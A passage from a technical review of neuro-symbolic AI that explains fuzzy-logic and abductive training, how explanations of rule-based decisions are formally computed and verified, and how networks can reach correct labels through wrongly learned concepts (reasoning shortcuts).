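Logic Tensor Networks avoid the sum over assignments by changing the logic. As Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) explain in *Logic Tensor Networks*, every statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and neural networks supply the degrees for basic statements such as "this image shows an 8". Arithmetic then replaces the logical connectives. In one common version, product logic, the operations are:

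- not a = 1 − a
- a and b = a · b
- a or b = a + b − a · b

Training adjusts the networks so that the knowledge as a whole becomes as true as possible. Rules about all objects of a kind need an average of some sort. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), which applies the method to records such as loan applications, gives the usual formula for "for all":

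1 − ((1/n) Σ_i (1 − u_i)^p)^(1/p)

where u_1 to u_n are the degrees of truth for the individual objects and p sets the strictness. If a rule is fully true of three objects and true to degree 0.2 of a fourth, the result is 0.8 for p = 1 and 0.6 for p = 2. As p increases, the result approaches 0.2, the value of the worst case.

For the driving rule, product logic gives 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.92, which is exactly the probability. This match fails when a concept occurs more than once. If the red light has a value of 0.5 and the other concepts have 0, "red light or (pedestrian and cyclist)" gives 0.5. The equivalent formula "(red light or pedestrian) and (red light or cyclist)" gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because the calculation treats the two mentions of the red light as unrelated. Developers who write the same rule differently can therefore train different systems.

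How much this matters depends on the task. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* tested the approximation on Sudoku, where neighbouring constraints share cells. The approximation estimated the number of valid boards as practically zero, yet networks trained with it recognised close to 99% of digits. (One of the two Sudoku tasks provides no way to tell which digit is which, so its score allows digit names to be swapped.) On sums of long numbers, the approximation did much worse than exact methods, and nearly half the training runs failed. The paper's hypothesis is that treating each column separately can produce a carry out of one column that doesn't match the carry into the next, which weakens the training signal for the digits.

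### Working backwards from the label

Abductive learning keeps ordinary true-or-false logic. Abduction means reasoning from a conclusion to facts that would explain it. During training, the network picks its most likely concept values, and the reasoner checks whether they entail the correct label. If they do not, the reasoner looks for the nearest values that do:

ĉ = the assignment c′ closest to c̄ such that (c′, y) satisfies K

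where c̄ is the network's guess and y the correct label. The network then trains on ĉ as if a person had annotated it, and the cycle repeats. Such machine-made annotations are known as pseudo-labels.

Suppose the images show a 4 and a 5, the label is 9 and the network reads 3 and 5. Since 3 + 5 is 8, at least one digit must be wrong. The reasoner can reach 9 by changing the first digit, which gives 4 and 5, or the second, which gives 3 and 6. Both corrections change one digit, so the outcome depends on how the developers define the "closest" correction. If the reasoner chooses 3 and 6, it teaches the network two wrong digits. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) warns that later rounds can reinforce such mistakes. DeepProbLog would spread its training signal over all ten pairs that add up to 9, according to their probabilities, so it would commit less to an early guess.

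In return, the reasoner can be any program that finds consistent values, and it doesn't need to supply derivatives. *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (2018) aimed to avoid that requirement.

### Which methods guarantee that outputs obey the rules

Marra and colleagues distinguish between encouraging compliance and enforcing it. A penalty allows trade-offs: a network can accept a few violations in exchange for better accuracy elsewhere. A layer that applies the rules to every prediction does not. Marconato and colleagues compare the four methods on this point:

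| Method | Role of the rules at prediction time | Do outputs obey the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic sum (DeepProbLog) | Determine each label's probability | Guaranteed |
| Semantic loss | None | Encouraged |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Score each label against the likeliest concept values | Usually, but not if those values already break a rule |
| Abductive learning | Derive the label from the predicted concept values | Guaranteed |

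Developers can also enforce constraints among a network's outputs directly. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) describes a final layer that combines the network's probabilities with a compiled constraint, so the network cannot output combinations that violate it.

The probabilistic sum guarantees only that a label has a probability of zero if no possible assignment supports it. When "red light" and "pedestrian" are both at 0.4, for example, the car stops, but a display that rounds the concepts would show "no red light, no pedestrian, stop". The system has followed its rules, but the displayed values contradict them. Developers can show the probabilities instead, or search for the most probable combination of concepts and label that the rules allow. In this example, the search would return "no red light, no pedestrian, go", which is consistent with the rules,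 but "go" is less probable than "stop".

The guarantee also does not cover mistakes in the concept values. According to Marra and colleagues, safety layers that block an agent's forbidden actions have the same limit, because their guarantees depend on assumptions about perception.

### Rules that the system learns

In the examples so far, people wrote the rules. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Deep Concept Reasoner, which builds rules for tasks where nobody knows them. It represents each concept as both a degree of truth and an embedding, a vector that can hold more detail than a single number. For each class, two small networks read the embeddings. One outputs whether a concept is relevant to the current input, and the other outputs whether the rule should contain the concept or its negation. The system joins the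 relevant concepts, or their negations, with "and" and evaluates the resulting rule using only the degrees of truth.

For a picture of a banana, the steps might look like this:

| Concept | Degree of truth | Relevant? | Form in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 1 | No | Omitted |
| Round | 0 | Yes | Not round |
| Yellow | 1 | Yes | Yellow |

The rule "banana if and only if not round and yellow" evaluates to true. On digit addition, the Deep Concept Reasoner got 97.4% of sums right without being given the rules of addition, compared with 97.2–98.0% for four systems that were given them. The rules it learned were also correct. For a sum of 17, it required a 9 and an 8 in either order.

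A traffic rule that a person wrote is a premise that someone can check before the car drives, whereas the Deep Concept Reasoner outputs a new rule for every input. Given two images with the same concept values, a red light and no pedestrian, it could write "stop if red light" for the first and "stop if pedestrian" for the second, so the car would stop only for the first. Each rule would correctly describe the last step of its decision, but neither would show why the rules differ, because that reason is in the embeddings, which nobody can read.

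The embeddings do affect results. Barbiero and colleagues report the largest gains over other readable models on tasks where the embeddings contained more information than the degrees of truth. To summarise a class, they join the rules for all training examples with "or", but acknowledge that this only approximates the model's overall behaviour.

Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024) respond to this problem in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*. Their model learns a fixed set of rules, and a network selects one of them for each input. People can read all the rules in advance, add their own, and use a program to verify that certain properties hold whichever rule the network selects. Debot and colleagues verified that a model trained on photographs of celebrities never predicts wavy hair for someone it classifies as bald.

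The network's selection of a rule remains opaque, and it can influence the conclusion more than the rules do. Debot and colleagues prove that three rules are enough for the selecting network to produce any label, whatever the concept values. One rule is always true, one requires every concept to be present and one requires every concept to be absent. The network can predict "yes" by selecting the first rule and "no" by selecting whichever of the other two is false for the current input. Anyone who read the rulebook would notice such odd rules, and the training method favours rules that resemble the concept patterns they apply to.

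Their experiments show a milder form of the effect. When they removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1 from the addition task, the accuracy of three models that could use only the remaining concepts fell from about 97% to between 73% and 78%, while the rulebook model still reached 95%. The missing information must have come through the selecting network, which receives the images directly, so the selected rule cannot be the whole reason for the answer.

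## How an explanation is computed, and what it guarantees

When the car stops for a red light, developers can explain the decision by listing every rule the program applied. They can also show only the facts that were enough to force the decision, or describe a change that would have reversed it. Each explanation needs a different computation and has a different guarantee.

### Four forms of explanation

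Suppose the program in the driving example rounds the probabilities of 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian", then checks for a pedestrian and after that for a red light. Its decision to stop has at least four explanations:

| Form | Explanation of "stop" |
|---|---|
| Rule trace | There is no pedestrian. There is a red light, so stop. |
| Most probable concept assignment | Red light, no pedestrian (probability 0.72) |
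| Minimal sufficient reason | Red light |
| Contrastive change | Without the red light, the car would go. |

The rule trace is an old form of explanation. The early medical expert system MYCIN could show which rules had led to a diagnosis, as the review *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) notes. Only the trace describes the steps the reasoner took, but it includes steps that made no difference to the conclusion, such as the check for a pedestrian. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) gives the example of a planning program that may only move coloured blocks. Even if every block is coloured, "coloured" appears in the trace of each move.

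The most probable assignment is easy to read, but, as the previous section showed, it can contradict the decision that the probabilistic sum favours.

A minimal sufficient reason leaves out everything the decision does not depend on. A contrastive explanation describes how the input would have to differ for another outcome, which is what a rejected loan applicant may most want to know. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) built *REASONX*, a tool that produces both kinds of explanation for decision trees.

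### Abductive explanations

Researchers who use logic to prove properties of explanations call a minimal sufficient reason an abductive explanation. Suppose a function κ maps the input values v = (v_1, …, v_m) to a conclusion c. The inputs can be concept values or pixels. An abductive explanation is a set X of inputs such that

for all x: if x_i = v_i for every i in X, then κ(x) = c

and no smaller set inside X has this property. In other words, the values in X force the conclusion whatever the other inputs are, and none of them is superfluous.

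If the image contains a red light and no pedestrian, the only abductive explanation of "stop" is the red light. If it contains both a red light and a pedestrian, there are two explanations, because either is enough. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) points out that one input can have several distinct explanations. "Go" has only one explanation, which is "no red light" and "no pedestrian" together.

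The result also depends on which combinations of values count as possible. If the developers add a rule that red and green cannot both be lit, "green light" and "no pedestrian" together also explain "go", because a green light now rules out a red one.

The definition also works for probabilities. Suppose the car stops whenever "stop" is more probable than "go". If "red light" has a probability of 0.9, "stop" has a probability of at least 0.9 whatever the probability of a pedestrian, so the 0.9 is a sufficient reason. If both concepts have a probability of 0.4, neither is enough on its own, because "stop" would fall to 0.4 if the other concept's probability were 0. The explanation then has to include both probabilities and can't be shortened to a single fact such as "there was a red light".

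An abductive explanation can be narrower than a rule because it fixes inputs at their exact values. State and colleagues describe a cup of water in a room at temperature T_1, with a heater that adds T_2. The water is liquid if 0 < T_1 + T_2 < 100. For T_1 = −10 and T_2 = 20, the abductive explanation fixes both temperatures at those values, while the rule covers every pair whose sum is between 0 and 100.

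The name is a little misleading, because in abductive learning, as in logic generally, abduction is something else. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) defines it for a theory T, an observation O and a set of assumptions E:

T ∪ E ⊨ O, where T ∪ E is consistent

Abduction can mean finding assumptions that are consistent with a theory and, together with it, entail an observation. NeuroLog, a training framework that *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (2026) builds on, uses abduction in this sense. It generates every set of facts that would prove the training label and weights the facts by the network's outputs. For the label "stop", one such set is "pedestrian", even if the network found no pedestrian. An abductive explanation, by contrast, can only contain values that the network did output.

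A contrastive explanation has a matching definition. It is a minimal set X of inputs such that

for some x: x_i = v_i for every i not in X, and κ(x) ≠ c

so changing only the inputs in X can change the conclusion. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, use a known connection between the two definitions. Every abductive explanation shares at least one input with every contrastive explanation. If they had none in common, someone could change the contrastive inputs and leave the abductive ones alone, and the conclusion would have to both change and stay the same. A program that has found all explanations of one kind can therefore work out all those of the other. For an image with a red light and a pedestrian, either one forces "stop", so a contrastive explanation has to remove both.

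### Finding an explanation through a contradiction

*Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Paul, Yu and colleagues, 2024) turns the search for an abductive explanation into a search for a contradiction. The method gives a solver hard constraints H, which must hold, and soft constraints. H consists of the rules and the statement that the conclusion is false. Each soft constraint states the value of one concept. Because the rules derive the conclusion from these values, the constraints cannot all be true.

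A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a set μ of soft constraints that contradicts H, but no proper subset of μ does. If μ contradicts "the conclusion is false", every input with the values in μ leads to the conclusion, which is the definition of an abductive explanation.

Their example compares two handwritten binary numbers, 000 above 101. The system has to decide whether the top number is greater, and it answers "no". Call the top digits a, b, c and the bottom digits d, e, f. To explain "no", the solver assumes the opposite as a hard constraint:

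4a + 2b + c > 4d + 2e + f

The soft constraints are a = 0, b = 0, c = 0, d = 1, e = 0 and f = 1. A simple solver removes one of them at a time and checks whether the rest still contradict the hard constraint. If they do, it leaves the removed constraint out for good. If not, it puts the constraint back. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reviews the same deletion procedure for neural networks. Here it needs six checks, and the result depends on their order:

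| Search | Digits in the explanation | Why the top number cannot be greater |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion from a to f | b = 0, d = 1, f = 1 | It is at most 5, and the bottom number is at least 5. |
| Deletion from f to a | a = 0, b = 0, c = 0 | It is 0. |
| Search for the smallest set | a = 0, d = 1 | It is at most 3, and the bottom number is at least 4. |

There are five minimal explanations, four with three digits and one with two. None contains e, because a 0 in that place only makes the bottom number smaller. Paul and colleagues use a program that finds a smallest explanation, so they get the two leading digits, which are also what a person would look at.

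All five explanations are true, but none describes the steps of the computation. The rule uses all six digits to work out both numbers before it compares them. An abductive explanation shows which values are enough to determine the answer, but a trace is needed to show how the reasoner reached it.

### From digits to pixels

The two leading digits explain the answer "no", but a neural network produced those digits from images. Paul and colleagues therefore compute explanations hierarchically. They write the whole system as

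c = κ_σ(κ_η(x_1), …, κ_η(x_n))

where x_1 to x_n are separate images, κ_η is the network that classifies each of them, and κ_σ is the reasoner. Their method works backwards:

1. Find an abductive explanation of the conclusion c in terms of the network's outputs. In the example, this is a = 0 and d = 1.
2. For each of those outputs, find an abductive explanation in terms of the pixels of its own image.
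3. Combine the sets of pixels.

The pixel step uses the same idea, with the network in place of the rules. Marabou, a program that verifies properties of neural networks, searches for an image that keeps certain pixels of a unchanged but that the network does not classify as 0. If no such image exists, the fixed pixels are sufficient for the classification. The method uses this test to try freeing the pixels one at a time. It ignores the images of b, c, e and f because the answer does not depend on them.

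The finished explanation guarantees that the system will answer "no" as long as the selected pixels in the images of a and d stay the same. This holds even if every other pixel in those two images changes and the other four images are replaced entirely.

Users can get a smaller explanation by accepting a weaker guarantee, which covers only images within a distance ε of the original. At ε = 1 the guarantee covers all possible images, while at ε = 0.3 it covers only moderate changes.

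Paul and colleagues state that the combined set of pixels is minimal if the set of digits and each separate set of pixels are minimal. With binary digits, for example, if we free one more pixel in the image of a, the network will classify some version of that image as 1. The leading digit of the top number then becomes uncertain, and the top number can be greater.

The argument has a gap for concepts with more than two values. Suppose a rule only requires a digit to be at least 8, and the image shows a 9. The method looks for pixels that force the network to output exactly 9, although fewer pixels might be enough to force "8 or 9". The selected pixels still guarantee the conclusion, but some of them may be unnecessary.

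### Explanation sizes and running times

Paul and colleagues tested the method on six tasks. Two compared binary numbers, and three checked whether a string of handwritten digits matched a pattern, such as "starts with 1, contains 11 and ends with 0". The last was a puzzle based on Pacman. A network classified each cell of a 5 × 5 grid as empty, ghost, actor or flag, and a program computed the length of the shortest ghost-free path from the actor to the flag.

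Paul and colleagues wrote the programs in Scallop, a language that combines neural networks with logical rules, and trained the digit networks only on the final answers. The rules allowed these networks to be tiny, with two hidden layers of ten nodes each. The purely neural models trained for comparison had layers of up to 7,500 nodes. The neuro-symbolic system got 100% of the Pacman test cases right, and the purely neural model got 89%.

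To explain why the shortest path has a length of at least 5, a program can remove the ghosts one by one. If the path doesn't get shorter without a ghost, the explanation doesn't need that ghost. The explanation then consists of the actor, the flag and the ghosts that block a shorter route. To also explain why the shortest path is no longer than 5, the program would have to list the empty cells that make up a path of that length.

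Paul and colleagues compared their method with SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. They also used SHAP in place of Marabou in the pixel step. For Pacman, the averages were:

| Method | Pixels in the explanation | Time | Proven guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical with Marabou, ε = 1 | 16.2% | 8 min 13 s | For all images |
| Hierarchical with Marabou, ε = 0.2 | 10.3% | 10 min 4 s | For nearby images |
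| Hierarchical with SHAP | 17.3% | 1 s | None for the pixels |
| SHAP on the whole neuro-symbolic system | 4.6% | 20 h 45 min | None |
| SHAP on the purely neural model | 70.4% | 5 min 14 s | None |

Over all six tasks, the hierarchical explanations with ε = 1 contained about 16% of the pixels, compared with about 60% for SHAP on the purely neural models. The comparison is not quite fair, because SHAP ranks pixels by importance and does not look for a minimal sufficient set. A small explanation also isn't necessarily a good one. SHAP's explanations were smallest when it was applied to the whole neuro-symbolic system, but their pixels were scattered over all the images, and Paul and colleagues found that these explanations made no sense.

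Most of the reduction on the Pacman task came from the rules. On average, the symbolic step kept 17.8% of the cells, or between four and five of the 25. The explanation with ε = 1 contained 16.2% of all pixels, which is about 90% of the pixels in those cells. It therefore shows clearly which cells mattered, but gives very little information about what in a cell made the network output "ghost". With ε = 0.2, the explanation contained just under 60% of the pixels in those cells.

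The order in which the method tries to free pixels also affects which ones remain. If it starts at the top left, it mostly frees pixels from the top of the image, and the explanation ends up near the bottom. Paul and colleagues start with dark pixels and pixels near the edges, because bright pixels near the centre are more likely to belong to a digit. This makes the explanations look better, but they then partly reflect the researchers' expectations rather than the network.

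### Shared images and larger networks

The method requires the network's inputs to be independent of one another, as they are when every digit has its own image. The driving example doesn't meet this requirement, because the network computes all three concepts from one photograph. The pixels that force "no red light" and those that force "no pedestrian" would together still guarantee "go", but the combined set might not be minimal, because pixels selected for one concept can make some of those selected for the other redundant.

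Size is a harder limit. The purely neural models were already too large for Marabou to explain in a reasonable time, because each check is a difficult search problem and every image needs many of them. When a verifier runs out of time, the usual procedure keeps any pixel that it hasn't proved irrelevant. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025), the explanation for a digit-recognition network with about 230,000 activation units therefore covered a large part of the image. The paper proposes dividing the pixels into three groups instead: those the verifier has proved irrelevant, those for which it has found a change that alters the prediction, and those it could not settle. In the paper's example, the second group is small and shows how the digit could turn into another one.

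In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) calculate rough upper limits on how much a whole group of pixels could affect the output, so they can free many pixels at once. If the estimate is too cautious, the explanation contains unnecessary pixels but is still sufficient. An exact verifier then removes as many of these as it can. On one digit-recognition network, the average explanation had 114 pixels and took 34 seconds, compared with 160 pixels and 57 seconds for the best earlier method. On one of two traffic-sign networks, the explanations were slightly larger than the earlier method's. The team also produced what it believes are the first formal explanations for a small residual network, a deeper design, on colour photographs. The guarantees hold only for very small changes, with ε at 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs.

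Despite this progress, verifiers still do not scale to state-of-the-art networks, according to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (November 2026). The paper also reports that finding a smallest sufficient explanation of a general neural network is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. Researchers believe that such problems are harder than NP-complete ones, so an efficient exact method is unlikely.

Canizales and colleagues explain an ordinary image classifier's predictions using concepts instead of pixels. They erase concepts from the classifier's internal representation of an image. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" was a sufficient reason for the prediction, because the classifier still predicted "ship" after they had erased all the other concepts on their list. Proving sufficiency would require testing every combination of the other concepts. They instead assume that restoring an erased concept never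 changes a correct prediction of "ship", so they only need to test the case where all the others are erased. Their experiments support this assumption but do not prove it, so their explanations have a weaker guarantee than Marabou's.

### What the pixel proof leaves open

A verifier examines the network's weights, but it proves only a statement about inputs and outputs, namely that the network will output 0 if these pixels stay the same. The proof doesn't show how the network computed the 0. Two networks that agree on every image have exactly the same abductive explanations, even if one detects strokes and the other compares the image with stored examples.

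The proof also does not show that the concept value is true. If the network mistakes a van's brake lights for a red light, the method will still find pixels that force this output. A viewer who sees that these pixels all lie on the van may notice the mistake. But if the explanation covers most of the picture, as it covered most of each Pacman cell, the viewer will learn little from it.

In a November 2026 position paper, Marra and colleagues similarly argue that explanations from an explicit reasoner are faithful to the symbolic computation but do not explain how the network produced its symbols. They suggest studying that separately, for example by identifying the circuits inside the network that compute the symbols. They call neuro-symbolic models interpretable by design only if the symbolic reasoning is not too complex and each symbol has the same meaning in the network and the reasoner.

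Their claim of faithfulness fits rule traces best, because a minimal sufficient reason can omit most of what the reasoner used, as in the binary numbers example. Marra and colleagues also consider it an open problem to determine when guarantees for individual components extend to a complete system. The hierarchical method solves one case, since if the pixels force the concept values and the concept values force the conclusion, then the pixels force the conclusion.

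### Evidence from human readers

A proof that an explanation is correct does not show that people understand it or make better decisions with it. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025 that combine deep learning with symbolic explanations. They found that evaluation methods varied widely and that few studies involved human participants, though they do not say how many. They want researchers to measure how well an explanation agrees with the model, how many cases it covers and how stable it is, and to test whether people can use it to contest a decision. They list errors in the step from perception to symbols among the common failures of systems that produce reasoning traces.

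The review covers only English-language papers from highly ranked journals and conferences and leaves out preprints, so it may have missed some user studies. Stan and colleagues report that their conclusions stayed the same when they dropped the requirement for highly ranked venues.

They also cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others (2021) on transparent models in general. Among the 3,800 participants, those who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, probably because they had too much information and tended to stay close to the model's answer.

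Saribatur and colleagues tested whether shorter rule traces are easier to use. Their 99 participants learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti, for example by whether a cactus grows slowly. For each kind, they saw two examples with explanations and then classified six new cases without explanations. One group saw full traces. A second saw traces that merged details with the same effect, such as "water or mud" for two habitats. A third saw traces that left out details irrelevant to the classification, and a fourth saw traces with both changes.

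Participants whose traces merged details made fewer mistakes than those who saw full traces, whether or not the traces also left out irrelevant details. The overall effect on accuracy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Participants whose traces had both changes also answered faster than those who saw full traces. Saribatur and colleagues attribute the faster answers to leaving out irrelevant details, but they report no significant gain in speed for the 15 people whose traces had only that change. Confidence did not differ significantly between the groups.

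The study used no neural network, and the attributes in every explanation were correct, so it can't show whether a shorter explanation makes it easier or harder to notice that a network has supplied a false concept value.

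## How correct conclusions can rest on wrongly learned concepts

If developers train the driving system only on the labels "stop" and "go", the network may learn to output "pedestrian" for red lights and "red light" for pedestrians. The car still stops exactly when it should, because the rule requires a stop in both cases.

In a reasoning shortcut, the labels are right but the concepts have the wrong meanings. For example, a car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights stops when someone crosses at a green light, but its explanation is that the light is red. The rule trace correctly records what the reasoner did, and the only minimal sufficient reason for stopping is also "red light", yet both explanations are wrong about the street. A passenger who compares them with the road could notice the error, but someone who checks only the car's decisions could not.

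Ordinary shortcut learning has a different cause, a correlation in the images. A network might output "red light" whenever the cars ahead stand still, which makes the car stop for no reason when traffic is queuing at a green light. The swapped network never causes this mistake, because it distinguishes pedestrians from red lights perfectly and only swaps their names.

### The same network in an ambulance

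The names start to matter when someone reuses the network with other rules. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), the paper that first defined reasoning shortcuts formally, gives the example of an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. It must still stop for pedestrians. If its developers take the swapped network from the car and change only the rule, this happens:

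| On the road | Network's output | Car's decision | Ambulance's decision | Correct for the ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The car makes the right decision in all four situations, but the ambulance waits at a red light when nobody is on the road and drives on when a pedestrian is in front of it.

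Marconato and colleagues describe two other ways the error can spread. If developers train the network further with a new rule about stop signs, it might learn to treat stop signs and red lights as the same thing. The error can also undermine formal verification. An engineer who wants to prove that a vehicle always stops for pedestrians needs a formal definition of "pedestrian", and in neuro-symbolic verification a trained network supplies it. If that network has swapped pedestrians and red lights, a successful proof would show only that the vehicle always stops for red lights.

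If the car only ever uses the original rule, the shortcut does not make its driving any worse. Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts leave label accuracy intact. Shortcuts also leave rule compliance intact, because the reasoner applies the rules to whatever concept values it receives. A system can therefore be accurate and provably obey its rules while giving wrong explanations. Marra and colleagues likewise conclude that a correct answer does not show that the system interpreted its symbols as the user intended.

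### Counting the shortcuts

To count shortcuts, we need to separate the true concept values g from the learned values c. Let f be the concept extractor. Marconato and colleagues define a map α that shows what the network outputs, on average, for inputs with the true values g:

α(g) = the average of f(x) over all inputs x whose true concept values are g

A map is deterministic if it sends each combination of true values to a single combination of learned values. The correct map leaves every combination unchanged. If β(c) is the label that the reasoner derives from c, a deterministic shortcut is any other map for which β(α(g)) = β(g) on the training data. The number of deterministic shortcuts is

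N = Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1

The sum runs over all maps that the network can learn. The term in brackets contributes 1 if a map preserves every label and 0 otherwise, and the final −1 removes the correct map. A task has deterministic shortcuts if N is greater than 0.

If the driving rule has only two concepts, "pedestrian" and "red light", and the training data contain all four combinations, the label is "go" when neither is present and "stop" for the other three combinations. A map preserves the labels if it leaves the "go" combination unchanged and sends each "stop" combination to any of the three. There are 1 × 3³ = 27 such maps. One of them changes nothing, and the other 26 are shortcuts. One shortcut swaps the two concepts, and another maps every "stop" combination to "red light, no pedestrian".

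If we add "green light", which the rule does not use, two combinations fit "go" and six fit "stop". The number of label-preserving maps rises to 2² × 6⁶ = 186,624. In general, a label that fits M combinations multiplies the number by M^M.

The full BDD-OIA task leaves far more room for error. Xu found that the task's rules derive four actions from 20 yes-or-no concepts (*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, 2026). The 21st concept, "road clear", follows from four of the others. The 20 concepts have about a million possible combinations, but the actions have at most 16, so each combination of actions fits at least 65,000 combinations of concepts on average.

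### What determines the count

The rules are the most obvious influence on whether shortcuts exist. If the label is 2c₁ + c₂ for two yes-or-no concepts, the four combinations give the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each label determines both concepts and there are no shortcuts. If the label is "c₁ or c₂", three combinations share a label and the network can confuse them. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as when a rule treats pedestrians and red lights the same way.

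The training data also affect whether a network can reach correct conclusions from wrong concepts. Suppose a network reads handwritten digits one at a time, and the training set has only two pairs: a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. The network could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 maps from written digits to values fit the data, and 59 of them are wrong. Adding a pair of 5s with the sum 10, and a 5 and a 3 with the sum 8, rules out all 59 shortcuts. With the pair of 5s, the network must read the 5 correctly to get the sum right, and therefore the 4 as well. The other new pair then leaves only one possible value for the 3, and so for the 2.

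The last two factors are which maps the network can learn and what the training objective rewards. A network that processes each object separately can learn fewer maps than one that processes all the objects together. An objective that rewards more than correct labels can also exclude some maps, as the next section describes.

DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning have the same deterministic shortcuts, because all three derive the same label from the same concept values when the network is certain of those values.

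### Two bits and their XOR

The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. It is small enough to count every map by hand. Each of the four combinations can go to any of four combinations, which gives 4⁴ = 256 maps. A map preserves the labels if it sends 00 and 11 to either 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 to either 01 or 10. There are 2² × 2² = 16 such maps, and 15 of them are shortcuts. Here are two:

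| True bits | XOR | Correct map | Collapse | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 00 | 00 | 11 |
| 01 | 1 | 01 | 01 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 01 | 01 |
| 11 | 0 | 11 | 00 | 00 |

Renaming 0 as 1 and 1 as 0 is enough to repair a flip, but no renaming can recover the true bits after a collapse, because the network gives the same output for 01 and 10. The three-digit DeepProbLog experiment in an earlier section produced an extreme collapse, in which the network read every digit as 0.

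Now suppose the network reads each bit separately with the same weights, so both bits must pass through the same map. A single bit has only four possible maps: keep it, swap 0 and 1, always output 0, or always output 1. The last two make every XOR equal to 0, which is wrong for 01 and 10. Only the correct map and the swap remain, so the number of shortcuts falls from 15 to one.

No amount of training data can remove this last shortcut, because swapping 0 and 1 in both bits never changes whether they differ. Changing the rule so that the label is the sum of the bits can remove it, because the swap then turns 0 + 0 into 1 + 1, which changes the label from 0 to 2.

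### Why unlimited clean data does not help

Additional data remove a shortcut only if they contain a combination of true concepts for which the shortcut gives the wrong label. In the addition example, two extra pairs of digits were enough to remove every shortcut. In the driving example with two concepts, more data cannot remove the swap, because the training data already contain all four combinations and the swap gives the right label for each.

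More images would not help, because they would only repeat these combinations. For every image, the correct network and the swapped network assign the same probability to the correct label. The training loss depends only on these probabilities, so it is the same for both networks. Removing errors from the labels would not help either, since both networks already fit correct labels perfectly.

Marconato and colleagues show that if the rules derive the same label from different concept values, more than one concept extractor can achieve the maximum likelihood, even with infinite data and correct rules. Training may still happen to find the right concepts, but the labels aren't enough to determine whether it did.

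### When correct labels guarantee correct concepts

There is a positive result as well. If a task has no deterministic shortcuts, any network that achieves the maximum likelihood has learned the true concepts. The theorem has four assumptions:

1. The label depends on the input only through the true concepts, and the reasoner has the correct rules.
2. Each input determines its true concept values.
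3. Each combination of concept values determines a single label.
4. The reasoner satisfies a condition called extremality.

Extremality is about networks that divide their probability between several combinations of concept values. Let c and c′ be two combinations that lead to different labels, and let β(·)_y be the probability of label y. For every λ between 0 and 1, extremality requires

max_y β(λc + (1 − λ)c′)_y < max(max_y β(c)_y, max_y β(c′)_y)

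The condition requires a mixture of the two combinations to make the reasoner less confident than the better of the two would alone. For example, the digits 0 and 1 sum to 1 with certainty, and the digits 0 and 2 sum to 2. If a network assigns each reading a probability of 0.5, neither sum has a probability above 0.5. DeepProbLog and other methods based on the probabilistic sum satisfy the condition, as do Logic Tensor Networks with suitable operators.

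This assumption is necessary because the count covers only deterministic maps, and a network could also mix two readings that lead to the same label without increasing its loss. With the probabilistic sum, however, every such shortcut is a mixture of deterministic maps that preserve the labels, so none exists if the correct map is the only one.

The other assumptions can fail on real roads. A fallen branch violates the first assumption because it makes "stop" the right label although no concept describes the branch. A van that hides a pedestrian violates the second. The theorem also applies to a network that has reached the exact optimum, which real training only approaches.

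The count is also rarely zero at first. If the network can learn any map and the data contain every combination of concepts, the count is zero only when each label fits exactly one combination, in which case the labels amount to concept annotations. For most tasks, the theorem becomes useful only after developers have excluded some maps.

Reading each object separately with the same network can be enough. Marconato and colleagues review a 2023 result by Wang and others for inputs that consist of k objects of the same kind, such as two digits. The condition is that if all k objects have the same value, the label reveals that value. Addition passes this test, because two equal digits add up to 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18. XOR fails it, because 00 and 11 have the same label. If a task passes, then as the label error approaches zero,

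concept error ≤ O((label error)^(1/k))

For two digits, the square root comes from how often both images are misread. Suppose a share p of all images show a 4 that the network reads as a 9. If the images in a pair are independent, a share p² of pairs contain two misread 4s, and their sum comes out as 18 instead of 8. The label error is therefore at least p², so p is at most the square root of the label error. Even if 99% of sums are correct, this bound only guarantees that p is at most 10%.

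The training data must contain pairs of equal digits. The earlier two-pair training set uses the same addition rule but has 59 shortcuts, because neither pair has equal digits.

### How much the rules reveal

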